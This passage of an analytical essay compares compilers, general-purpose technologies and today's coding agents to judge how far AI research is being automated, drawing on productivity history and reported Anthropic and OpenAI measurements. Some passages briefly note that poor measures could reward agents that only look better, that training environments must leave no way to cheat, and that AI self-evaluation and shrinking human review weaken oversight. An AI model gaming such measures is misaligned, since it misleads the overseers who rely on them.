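2. This first compiler translates the same source code again, now using the new rule. The second compiler runs faster and takes eight minutes to compile GCC.
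3. The second compiler translates the same source code once more. This produces a third compiler that is identical to the second and also takes eight minutes.

The improvement stops because a compiler's speed doesn't affect its output. The second compiler runs faster than the first, but both apply the same new rules to the same source code and produce the same result, so further passes would change nothing.

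GCC's engineers use this to look for errors. GCC's *Makefile Targets* explains that the build compares the results of the second and third stages, because a compiler should produce the same files however it was compiled. GCC's installation guide says that a difference normally means the second-stage compiler has compiled GCC incorrectly. On speed, the documentation claims only that a compiler built this way "could also have better performance".

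The compiler keeps improving only if something changes its source code on every pass. Engineers have done this for decades, using each version of GCC to help build the next. Dean Ball calls this weak recursion. A coding agent could write the changes instead, but a faster compiler wouldn't make the agent better at thinking of new rules. The agent would probably find the easiest improvements first and then fewer and fewer.

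A self-sustaining loop would have to improve whatever finds the improvements, which in AI would be the agents' own research skill. Such a loop would be harder to check than GCC's. Engineers know something is wrong if two compilers that should match produce different files. But a better AI researcher should produce different work from its predecessor, so people would need a way to tell which differences are improvements. A poor measure could reward agents that only looked better.

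### Comparing the three

The table compares a compiler, an operating system and a coding agent of the kind available in 2026.

| Question | Compiler | Operating system | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the input fix the correct output? | Yes, as far as behaviour is concerned. The source code determines what the program must do, though different machine code can do it. | Mostly. A program should get the same results wherever its information is stored, but several ways of managing memory can achieve this. | Often not. Many different booking pages could satisfy the same request. |
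| Who sets the goal? | The programmer, in complete detail. | Its designers and the people who run the computer. | Usually a person. The agent fills in many of the smaller goals. |
| What happens on inputs the designers did not foresee? | It reports an error or applies its usual rules. | It applies its usual rules, which may work badly. | It usually attempts the task and may succeed, fail or do something the user didn't want. |
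| Can it do unrelated work? | No. | No, though it can run programs that do. | Yes, to some extent. The same model can translate a poem or answer a legal question. |
| Does its output improve its successor? | It can make the next compiler faster once. People supply the new ideas. | Indirectly, by helping engineers work on the next version. | It can, if it finds better ways to train models. People have mostly chosen the goals so far. |

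How fully a person's instructions specify a program greatly affects how they can check it. With FORTRAN, Backus and colleagues could tell scientists to look for mistakes only in the FORTRAN program, because correcting it would correct the machine code. For the same reason, people rarely read a compiler's output today. A request to a coding agent leaves too much unspecified for this to work, so someone has to read the code the agent wrote or write tests that describe what it should do, and the tests can miss things too.

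### What the comparison shows about ability

Compilers are a good counterexample to the simplest argument from ability, that a machine that writes most of the code must have most of a programmer's abilities. Within about a year, the FORTRAN compiler was writing most of the machine instructions at many sites, but it could only translate. Virtual memory is a similar example, because it replaced planning that had relied on people's understanding of their programs.

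Compilers are a much weaker counterexample to arguments based on what coding agents do beyond translation. Engineers wrote the rules that FORTRAN's translator followed, so its success mainly showed how well they understood the problem. Nobody writes a rule for each fault that a coding agent repairs, and the models behind these agents can also do work unrelated to programming. No compiler had these abilities, so the fact that compilers weren't intelligent is weak evidence about systems that have them.

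FORTRAN, like chess, is a reason to distrust intuitions about which tasks need intelligence. Programmers found that efficient coding needed less general ability than they had thought, and people who think software design requires human inventiveness may find the same.

### What the comparison shows about acceleration

The comparison with compilers is a stronger objection to a hasty version of the argument from acceleration, which infers that AGI is close because AI speeds up AI research. Backus correctly predicted in 1958 that automatic programming would help AI researchers. They have used compilers ever since, yet nearly 70 years later people still disagree about whether AGI is close.

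Compilers also show that a large gain in one part of a job can be a smaller gain for the job as a whole, as it was for the Service Bureau Corporation's costs. Later gains from the same kind of tool tend to be smaller too. Brooks thought high-level languages brought their biggest benefit with the first move away from machine code, because that move removed the most unnecessary work.

These limits exist partly because a compiler can only translate. When design or testing became the slowest part of the work, people still had to do it. Coding agents could escape these limits by taking over whatever slows the research down. But if they can't learn to choose good research problems, that could limit them much as design limited compilers.

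The GCC example also helps distinguish two kinds of AI progress that can look alike in a company's reports. The first makes the same work run faster. Claude Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up of a small training program resembles a compiler's improvement in this way, because the same training finishes sooner, up to the limit set by the chips. The company can use the saved time for more experiments. The second kind is a new training method, which could make the next agent better at finding training methods. A compiler gains no such ability by recompiling the same source code.

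## What the internet and other general-purpose technologies did to research and growth

In 1987, thirty years after IBM released FORTRAN, the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American firms had spent heavily on computers, yet output per hour of work was growing more slowly than it had in the 1960s. Karpathy similarly expects that AI won't visibly change the growth trend. If transformative technologies generally don't visibly change growth, that would be a reason to expect little from AI, however much engineering it takes over.

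### Steady growth and its exceptions

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, which doubles it every 35 years. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time, but it would be hard to tell when from a chart of the growth rate. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in a draft of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, describe the rate since 1870 as relatively stable or even declining.

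Nobody knows what growth would have been without the inventions, so they may have affected it even though the rate stayed steady. For example, if the gains from steam were running out when electricity arrived, electricity may have kept growth at 2% when it would otherwise have fallen to 1%.

US output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995 and by about 3% a year from 1995 to 2004. Economists look for the causes of such changes with *growth accounting*. They subtract from output growth the part they can attribute to extra hours of work and extra equipment. The remainder is growth in *total factor productivity* (TFP), which reflects better ways of using the same labour and equipment. Information technology contributed to both parts, because firms bought more computers, which count as equipment, and computer makers became much more efficient, which raised TFP. Most growth-accounting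 studies attribute the larger part of the late-1990s acceleration to information technology.

The acceleration ended around the time broadband and smartphones were spreading. Syverson (2022), in slides titled *The Productivity J-Curve*, reports that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries, including Australia, where it fell from 2.2% a year to 1.2%. Information technology seems to have raised US growth for about a decade. Nine years of growing 1.5 percentage points faster still leaves output per hour about 14% higher than it would have been, even after growth returns to its old rate.

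The Industrial Revolution is a bigger exception. For centuries before it, income per person in Britain grew so slowly that most people would have seen little change in their lifetimes. By the middle of the nineteenth century it was growing by about 1% a year, and it has never returned to the earlier slow growth. A rule based only on growth since 1870 leaves out the one period in which the growth rate changed permanently.

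Even that change was hard to see at first. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added very little to British growth before 1830. If growth figures had existed in 1800, an observer could reasonably have concluded from them that steam wasn't changing the trend. Historians still disagree about how much steam contributed to the Industrial Revolution, and one case is weak evidence of how often such changes happen. But it does show that the prediction "AI will follow the trend" depends on which precedent AI resembles, and growth statistics from AI's first few years can't settle that.

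### Why the gains come late

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used the history of electric motors to suggest an explanation for Solow's puzzle. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and it took another two decades for the share to reach about half. Manufacturing productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s.

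A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little besides fuel. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then put machines wherever the work required, often on a single floor, and stop one for repairs without stopping the others. The new layout meant a new building, and few owners wanted to pay for one while the old one was still usable. David suggested that computers might take similarly long to raise productivity, which began to rise about five years later.

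*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) adds a second reason, which is measurement. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to train people, redesign its processes and write new software. This work is a form of investment, but national accounts count much of it poorly or not at all.

Suppose a factory with 100 workers makes 100 tables a day. Ten of them then spend a year redesigning the layout around electric motors. Output falls to 90 tables a day, and measured productivity falls by 10%, because the statistics count the ten workers but not the better factory they are producing. The next year, 100 workers make 115 tables a day. Measured productivity rises by 28%, though it is only 15% above where it started, and part of that 15% is a return on the year of redesign. The statistics first understate productivity growth and then overstate it. On a graph,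 the dip and the later rise look like a J.

In the 2018 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied this to US data. When they counted the hidden investment that went with software and computer hardware, TFP was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The official figures therefore understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates, which is much less than the fall in US productivity growth after 2004. The 11.3% gap shows that the official figures had also understated growth before then, so the J-curve can explain only a small part of the slowdown. The effect of AI was "small but growing" at that point.

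Weak productivity growth in AI's early years is poor evidence for or against a later boom, because it is about equally likely either way. People sometimes cite the J-curve, in which productivity dips before it rises, as a reason to expect a boom after a slow start. But firms that reorganise around a new technology go through the same dip even if the technology never makes them more productive.

### What BITNET did for universities

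The argument from acceleration is about research, and researchers were among the first users of computer networks. BITNET, an early academic network that let scholars exchange email and data files, began in 1981 by linking the City University of New York and Yale. Three universities had joined by the end of that year and 225 by 1990. Economists can use records of when each university joined to compare research before and after.

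In *Restructuring Research*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006) studied 270 American universities that published in seven leading electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991. For each of the 36,315 possible pairs of universities, they checked whether researchers at the two had published a paper together in a given year. They then compared how collaboration changed after both universities in a pair joined BITNET with how it changed over the same period in pairs where at least one hadn't joined. This accounts for lasting differences between pairs and any general trend toward collaboration.

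Joint papers became about 40% more likely once both universities had joined BITNET. This was a large relative increase in a rare event, since the average pair published together in only about one year in 750. Growing ambition might have led universities both to join BITNET and to collaborate more, but two checks make that less likely. Collaboration didn't rise in the years before a pair was connected, or when only one of the two had joined. The second result is consistent with a network that two universities can use to communicate only if both are on it.

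Middle-ranking universities benefited most from BITNET. The chance of a joint paper between a top-ranked and a middle-ranked university rose by 133%. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that the network let researchers divide the work. A top university might run an experiment on expensive equipment, for instance, and send the data to colleagues nearby for analysis. The effect was largest when the two universities were close together, like MIT and Northeastern University in the Boston area, perhaps because people often come up with shared ideas when they meet.

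None of this shows that electrical engineering advanced faster. The seven journals published a fairly constant number of papers, so one group of universities could publish more only if another published less. Agrawal and Goldfarb say they can't tell whether BITNET raised overall research productivity.

Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, come closer to answering this by counting patents, which have no fixed total. They found that inventors connected to universities patented substantially more after BITNET arrived, mostly in new teams and in areas close to science. Corporate inventors without university connections did not patent more. The network therefore seems to have led to some additional inventions, at least among the people who could use it.

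### Better tools and constant progress

If networks and computers helped researchers this much, one might expect science and technology to have sped up. The published version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), finds that the opposite has happened to each researcher's contribution. Its basic equation is:

rate of progress = number of researchers × research productivity

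The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The industry kept up this pace for decades, but Bloom and colleagues calculate that doing so now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The multiple depends heavily on how one counts. The 2017 draft gave 75, and another version, which Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* quoted, gave 25. All of the estimates imply that research productivity fell, and the 2017 draft also found declines in crop yield research, cancer treatment research and more than 85% of the firms it examined. Across the US economy, according to a passage of the paper quoted by EdCentral, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

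Tools could still have helped a great deal. The 18-fold increase happened while chip designers were getting email, simulation software and much faster computers. Suppose these tools made each researcher three times as productive. The problems must then have become 54 times harder, since three times the productivity and 18 times the people only kept progress constant. Without the tools, the industry would have needed 54,000 researchers instead of 18,000, or progress would have been slower. We therefore can't infer much about a tool's value from constant progress.

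Better tools may even make the decline in research productivity look worse, because faster researchers also reach the hard problems sooner. In the 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in semiconductors may have fallen so quickly because so many people were working on them that they used up the easier ideas sooner.

Part of the decline comes from how economists define progress. Going from 10,000 transistors to 20,000 and going from 10 billion to 20 billion both count as one doubling, though the second adds a million times as many. Measured by the number of transistors added, each researcher is far more productive than in 1970. Equitable Growth objects that exponential growth shouldn't be the default just because it is easy to write down. The objection is fair, but a chip company whose customers expect a doubling every two years still has to hire the extra researchers.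 The choice of measure matters for AI too, because anyone who says that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down has to say what they are counting.

An 18-fold increase over about 45 years is roughly 6.5% a year. At that rate, a new tool that doubled every chip researcher's productivity once would make up for about 11 years of increasing difficulty, after which the industry would need to start adding researchers again. If AI coding tools also provide a one-time gain, they could greatly help AI research for a while without changing its long-run pace.

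AI could break this pattern by adding researchers as well as giving them better tools. Human researchers take decades to raise and train, which limits how quickly their number can grow. Chan, Winter and colleagues imagine millions of AI researchers running on one company's chips. Whether their number and quality would grow faster than the problems get harder depends on the feedback inside AI companies. The history of chips doesn't show whether this would happen, because chipmakers had to rely on human designers.

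### Whether the same lag is appearing in software

Programmers have adopted AI very quickly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that over 70% of developers reported using AI daily in 2026. Faster adoption doesn't guarantee that the benefits will come faster. Factory owners, for example, could buy electric motors long before they had buildings that suited them.

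In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who started using an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They measured several stages of work, including *commits* (saved sets of changes to a program) and *releases* (finished versions for people to use).

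Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, made 180% more commits. They worked on 50% more projects but made only 30% more releases. People who adopt a new tool may simply be starting a busy period, so Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other raised them by 23%, far less than the AI tools did.

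They explain the shrinking gains with a *weak-link* model. At each stage, someone has to combine the work from the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing code or deciding whether a program is ready. A large increase in one is a poor substitute for the other. In the version that best fits the data on autocomplete, if people's own effort stays the same and the previous stage supplies *x* times as much work, the output of the next stage is multiplied by:

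(0.75 × x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

In Demirer and colleagues' model, doubling the work from one stage raises the next stage's output by 43%. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 59%, and an unlimited supply would add almost nothing more. The gain shrinks again at every later stage. The researchers call the model highly stylised, and newer tools have already done better than it predicts because agents can also do some of the work at later stages. If agents learn to review and release software as well, much of the bottleneck could disappear.

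The gains shrink again when software reaches the public. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any app store where Demirer and colleagues measured it, and the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Many of the additional apps may be bad, or people may have limited time for apps and trouble finding the good ones. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. Their app store data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which includes nearly everything an AI company writes to train its models, so these results are a better guide to the market for apps than to the pace of AI research.

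Researchers studied a single company that has several hundred engineers and sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of *pull requests* (proposed changes to the code) accepted per engineer within a year. The company did not limit their spending on AI tools. The researchers found in the records of 802 developers that output per active developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level in the tenth month.

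He and colleagues attribute only part of this to AI, a 1.46-fold increase after allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company. Two stricter methods gave smaller average effects, of about 14% and 18%, which could be due to chance. The added changes were larger than before and included proportionally more new features and bug fixes, so people don't seem to have met the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But He and colleagues had no measure of what the added code was worth.

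Much of this resembles David's account of electric motors. AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The newer repositories may be like factories designed for electricity, though they also use more modern programming languages. Engineers also had to reorganise their work. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The company undid accepted changes no more often than before, but He and colleagues note that this measure can miss defects and code that is hard to maintain.

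Developers produced about 1.5 times their earlier output after three months and about twice their earlier output after nine. The J-curve explanation is that they were learning to use the tools well. But the models also improved during those months, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects. Demirer and colleagues also found growing gains from coding agents, and attribute them mainly to better models. If they are right, the delay came less from people reorganising their work than from waiting for better AI, and we can learn little about that kind of delay from the history of electric motors.

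In either case the delay was under a year at this company, compared with about 40 years for electric motors. Conditions there were unusually favourable, and many other companies will be slower. Software also makes up a small part of the economy. If it accounted for 3% of output and AI made it 30% more productive over three years, total output would rise by 0.9%, or 0.3 percentage points a year. An increase that small could easily go unnoticed among normal fluctuations in growth.

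### Growth as evidence of intelligence

Growth figures depend on how much a technology costs, how many people use it, how much of the economy it affects and how long people take to reorganise their work around it. These factors concern the technology's spread rather than its cognitive ability. Electric motors eventually transformed manufacturing without having any such ability. A machine with the full range of human abilities could leave growth at 2% for years if it were very expensive to run or barred by law from most jobs. Growth rates are therefore weak evidence for or against the argument from ability.

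Growth would be more informative if AI became labour itself, as Patel argues that AGI would. Past technologies took so long to raise growth partly because people had to do the redesigning, such as planning factories around electric motors. AI that was itself labour could do much of that work, so the delay should be shorter. Suppose a company sold a system that it described as able to do any office job, most firms could afford it and the law allowed them to use it freely. If growth was still 2% ten years later, the description was probably wrong. Today's coding agents haven't been tested this way, since they have been in wide use for only a short time and people still do much of the reviewing and decide what to build.

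## How much of AI research is automated, and what kind of work that is

People at AI companies review work and decide what to build, but they have handed much of the rest to AI systems. The share varies by stage of research.

### The stages of research

Suppose a team wonders whether a model would learn mathematics better if it saw the easy problems first. Someone decides whether the question is worth the time and computing power. The team then designs an experiment, writes the code, trains a few small models, fixes whatever breaks, and interprets the results. Finally, someone decides whether to use the method in the company's next large model.

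Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about which of these stages machines could take over. They expected writing prototype code, debugging, and monitoring training runs to be the easiest to automate. They thought choosing a research direction and interpreting results would be hardest, because both require careful reasoning about new situations. They were divided or unsure about the work in between, such as planning an experiment in detail or making a system run efficiently.

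All eight expected automation over the next five years to be mainly in implementation. The two most optimistic predicted that by 2029 agents would be able to turn a researcher's plain-language description into a working experiment, and that this could automate at least half of their own work. Karpathy's agent was doing much of this on a small scale by March 2026.

Epoch AI, the research organisation that published Owen's study, has since divided AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It also proposed a scale for measuring how much of a task AI does. OpenAI uses the phases to classify what its agents do, and Anthropic uses the scale.

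### Anthropic's automation levels

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents three measures, including how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Epoch's scale of automation levels (AL) runs from AL0 to AL5. The table combines the definitions and August 2026 shares from Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Campbell. The shares for AL3 and below come from subtraction.

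| Level | What the AI does | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing at AL0. At the levels above it, the AI assists a person. | Less than 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level request, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Everything from identifying a problem to putting the solution into use | None |

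The share of work at AL4, where Claude leads but a person still makes the request, rose from below 1% in February to 26% six months later. That is evidence that Claude can carry out research tasks with little guidance, but it is almost no evidence about whether Claude can choose them.

凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic produced these figures. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It organised them into a tree of 542 entries, of which 378 were the most specific kinds of task. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

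Claude was therefore rating Claude, and although using a separate model for the final judgement prevents some mistakes, two versions of Claude may well miss the same things. For example, both might accept a written record that "Claude fixed the training script" when an engineer had spent an hour explaining to it what was wrong. Anthropic calls the index a prototype and believes that other companies could reproduce it with their own data and outside validation. Until an outsider has checked the ratings, the large increase since February is more trustworthy than the exact figure of 26%, because a consistent bias would affect both months.

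A company-wide share can also hide whether AI leads entire lines of research, which matters most for self-improvement. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, which studies the risks of AI agents, points out that AI could lead every task in one line of research while people remained involved in most work overall. In a company with 100 projects of four tasks each, Claude would lead 25% of the work if it led one task in every project, and every project would still depend on people. It would also lead 25% if it led all four tasks in 25 projects, but those projects could run almost without people. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report the lines of research in which AI leads every task.

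### The share of code

The share of code that Claude writes is even higher. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* put it at 80% in June 2026, and Pistillo and colleagues report that by November Claude had written more than 90% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase.

This figure leaves out most of what people contribute. An engineer who asks for a new feature, rejects two versions and accepts the third has written none of the code but has made several of the decisions. The share also has little room left to rise. If Claude's share went from 95% to 99%, it would be hard to tell whether the agents had become more capable or engineers had stopped fixing small things by hand.

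As Claude wrote more code, human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. Some of this waiting must be harmless, since an agent that finishes at midnight and waits until morning may not delay anyone. But the figure is consistent with people writing less of the code and the work increasingly waiting on them.

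### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

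The definition of "intern" covers only work that someone else has specified, though the word may suggest a person learning to become a researcher. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or release a system.

OpenAI had an AI system review records of tasks people had given to agents. The system estimated how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded, excluding cases where the outcome was unclear. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. An intervention might be a researcher telling the agent that it was using the wrong dataset.

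In a November update with the same main title, OpenAI reported that agents' success rate when working on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate is presumably lower for tasks of several days. These figures are consistent with the intern claim if it means that agents can sometimes do tasks of that length with help, but they don't support it if it means that a researcher can hand over a three-day task and expect to get it back finished.

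The trend is harder to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Success rates can rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learn to avoid requests that agents handle badly, but they understate the improvement if researchers respond to better agents by trying harder tasks. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time, which suggests that the move to harder tasks matters, though grouping tasks by length should remove some of its effect.

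Researchers find the agents useful despite the failures. In October, each researcher's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, 11 times as much as in May. An agent-workday is worth less than a human workday, since much of it may go into failed attempts. But in an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a 2024 model and a mid-career engineer.

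Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the leading companies are close to fully handing over the execution of research to AI agents. This is plausible if it means only that agents write most of the code. Researchers cannot leave the work to them, because at OpenAI agents still fail at more than half of the tasks that would take a person an afternoon.

### Which tasks agents finish

OpenAI's figures for different kinds of task can be compared with what Owen's participants expected. The categories don't match exactly.

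| Work | Expected difficulty of automating it, 2024 | Agents' success rate at OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | Easier | 79% |
| Analysing results | Harder | 58% |
| Launching training runs | Unclear | 35% |
| Writing code to run finished models efficiently | Unclear | 25% |

The participants were right about monitoring. In early 2026, Chan and colleagues still considered the data on it limited, and noted that monitoring a large training run involves rules of thumb and improvised interventions. For example, a person might see a sudden jump in a graph of the model's errors and have to decide whether it will pass or a machine has failed.

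According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical tasks, but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. Most people expected machines to take over engineering before explaining and interpreting, and they seem to have been wrong about analysis, since agents did better at it than at engineering.

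One possible reason is that "analysis" covers both drawing a graph of 40 experiments and realising that all 40 share a flaw that makes them worthless. Researchers probably delegate the first kind of task more often than the second. Another possible reason is that failure is easier to see in engineering tasks. A program that serves a model to millions of users either works with the company's other systems or doesn't, but a mediocre summary can pass as a success, so the AI system that judged the outcomes may have been too lenient with the summaries.

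A Russian report on the same data, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that agents correctly handled 72% of technical questions but only 29% of tasks that involved building environments to train or test models. These environments have to reward the right behaviour and leave no easy way to cheat, so building one requires specifying a task for another AI system, which may be harder than doing one that is already specified.

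AI's answers to technical questions have changed daily work at OpenAI. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

High-level planning remained a minimal part of what agents wrote, according to OpenAI's September report. This alone doesn't show that people do nearly all of the planning, because plans are short. A decision to abandon a project might take one sentence, while the project's code runs to thousands of lines. Owen's participants similarly said that choosing a direction takes relatively little of a researcher's time but is crucial to a project's productivity. Agents could therefore take over almost all of AI research, measured by words or hours, without taking over planning, the part that matters most.

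### Hours on a benchmark, minutes at work

An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR measures it on a fixed set of tasks that a computer can score. At an 80% success rate, the horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

Time horizons in actual work are very different. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used OpenAI's and Google's own records to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. OpenAI has released figures for a series of months, while Google published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

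Naam calculates that benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as the workplace horizons at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The benchmark horizons are estimates, not METR measurements. They are extrapolated from a model's score on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, using a rule of thumb that every five points double the 80% horizon. The multiples imply benchmark horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI's agents and six for Google's. If the four hours that METR measured for Mythos were used instead, the gaps would be about 15-fold and 27-fold. This comparison is also imperfect because the models differ, but it shows that part of the gap depends on an extrapolation.

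The choice of 80% also matters a great deal. By a rough calculation from OpenAI's October results, the success rate would be 50% on tasks of about 2.2 hours and 80% on tasks of about 16 minutes. The published success rates were 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks, whose typical length is taken here as 2.8 hours, and 35% on tasks twice as long. These are odds of 0.85 to 1 and 0.54 to 1, so doubling the length multiplied the odds by 0.63. If every doubling has the same effect, the odds reach 1 to 1 (50%) and 4 to 1 (80%) at the two lengths given above.

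The second result happens to match Naam's adjusted figure, though it comes from only two data points, without adjustments. The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. If this is roughly right, agents at OpenAI became much better at long tasks in seven months but only slightly more reliable at short ones. This would also explain Naam's finding that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasters predict in their charts. The 50% horizon would show much faster progress in the same data.

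Agents could do much better on METR's tasks than at work for several reasons. One is how people estimate the length of a task. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, who might need a day to find a fault in an unfamiliar system, while a researcher who built the system might need an hour. An agent's horizon could therefore look much shorter at work even if its skill were the same. Naam says the difference between the two estimates could be as large as tenfold, which would reduce his gaps from 33-fold and 41-fold to about threefold and fourfold.

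Another reason is that METR's tasks have to be clear enough for a computer to score. At work, a researcher may make an ambiguous request, forget to mention a requirement or ask for something impossible. Such requests limit the success rate at every task length. If one request in five were impossible, a perfect agent would succeed 80% of the time, and an agent that made a few mistakes would have no 80% horizon.

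Naam raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the tools that agents use, which is how he arrived at 16 minutes. He says a larger or smaller adjustment would not change any of his overall conclusions much.

Leaving out the bad requests makes sense for estimating what the agents could do with perfect instructions, but an estimate of how close AI is to replacing a researcher should arguably include them, because human researchers get bad requests too. A good colleague asks what an ambiguous request means, or says when a plan won't work. Failing to do this is a real limitation of the agent, and METR's tasks would rarely reveal it.

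Naam thinks the workplace data should replace the benchmarks in forecasts. The workplace data are better evidence of how much AI research runs without people today. But they are harder to compare over time, because the tasks change from month to month and an AI system estimates both their length and their outcome. METR's fixed tasks are better for measuring whether one model is more capable than the last. Both kinds of evidence show that agents have improved quickly, but they give different estimates of how long an agent can be left alone. I think the estimates from the workplace data are much closer to the truth.

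### Tests on less specified research

A better test of research ability would give agents a question and let them decide how to investigate it. Kirgis and colleagues tried this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They worked with the researchers who wrote two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were still unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The researchers had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the agents' answers.

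R&D World reports that the agents used Claude Opus 4.8, and that a separate run used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to test whether the results depended on the model. In each of two cases, the agents received a paper's central question, six days, a $3,000 budget for model use, computing power for experiments and web access. They did all of the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected the resulting papers in both cases. The GPT-5.6 run, which covered one of the two questions, had a similar result.

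One would expect this pattern if agents could carry out research but not direct it. However, there are only two papers, and researchers may be hard on work that approaches their question differently than they did. The agents also had only $3,000 for six days, which is little by the standards of an AI company. At OpenAI in October, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of computing a day, and the heaviest tenth of users spent at least $23,000 a day. More attempts might have led to a better paper, or just to more papers that the researchers would have rejected.

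Karpathy's automated experiments succeeded under nearly opposite conditions. An analyst quoted by Kahn says the method has three parts: one file the agent may change, one measurable score to improve, and a fixed time limit for each experiment. Karpathy also wrote down what the agent should do, what it must leave alone, and when it should stop. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, tried the same method on company data and reported a 19% improvement after 37 experiments overnight.

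Karpathy thinks agents can improve any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, or that has a more efficient substitute, such as results from a smaller model. This covers a lot of AI research, though choosing the measure then becomes much of the difficulty. An agent can run hundreds of experiments to raise a model's score on a mathematics test, but someone has to decide whether the test measures the kind of mathematical ability they want, and they can't tell that from the score.

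Pistillo and colleagues mention a case between these two extremes, an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment. According to the company, "Direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played". Once a human had set the direction, the agents took over a stage that Owen's participants had considered uncertain.

Agents may also be getting better at judging what to do next. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. According to gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic compared a model's choice of next step in a research session with a person's and found the model's choice better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The TasteVal results, in which Claude Opus 5.5 beat human experts,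 also suggest that agents are improving at this.

These results weaken the claim that agents have no research judgement. They don't contradict the rejection of the two papers, because in each case somebody had already narrowed the options. Picking the better of two ideas is much easier than finding a good idea among everything one might try. Getting a series of choices right is also harder than getting one right. If a project depended on ten choices in a row and an agent made the right choice 90% of the time, it would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

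### Where the ideas came from

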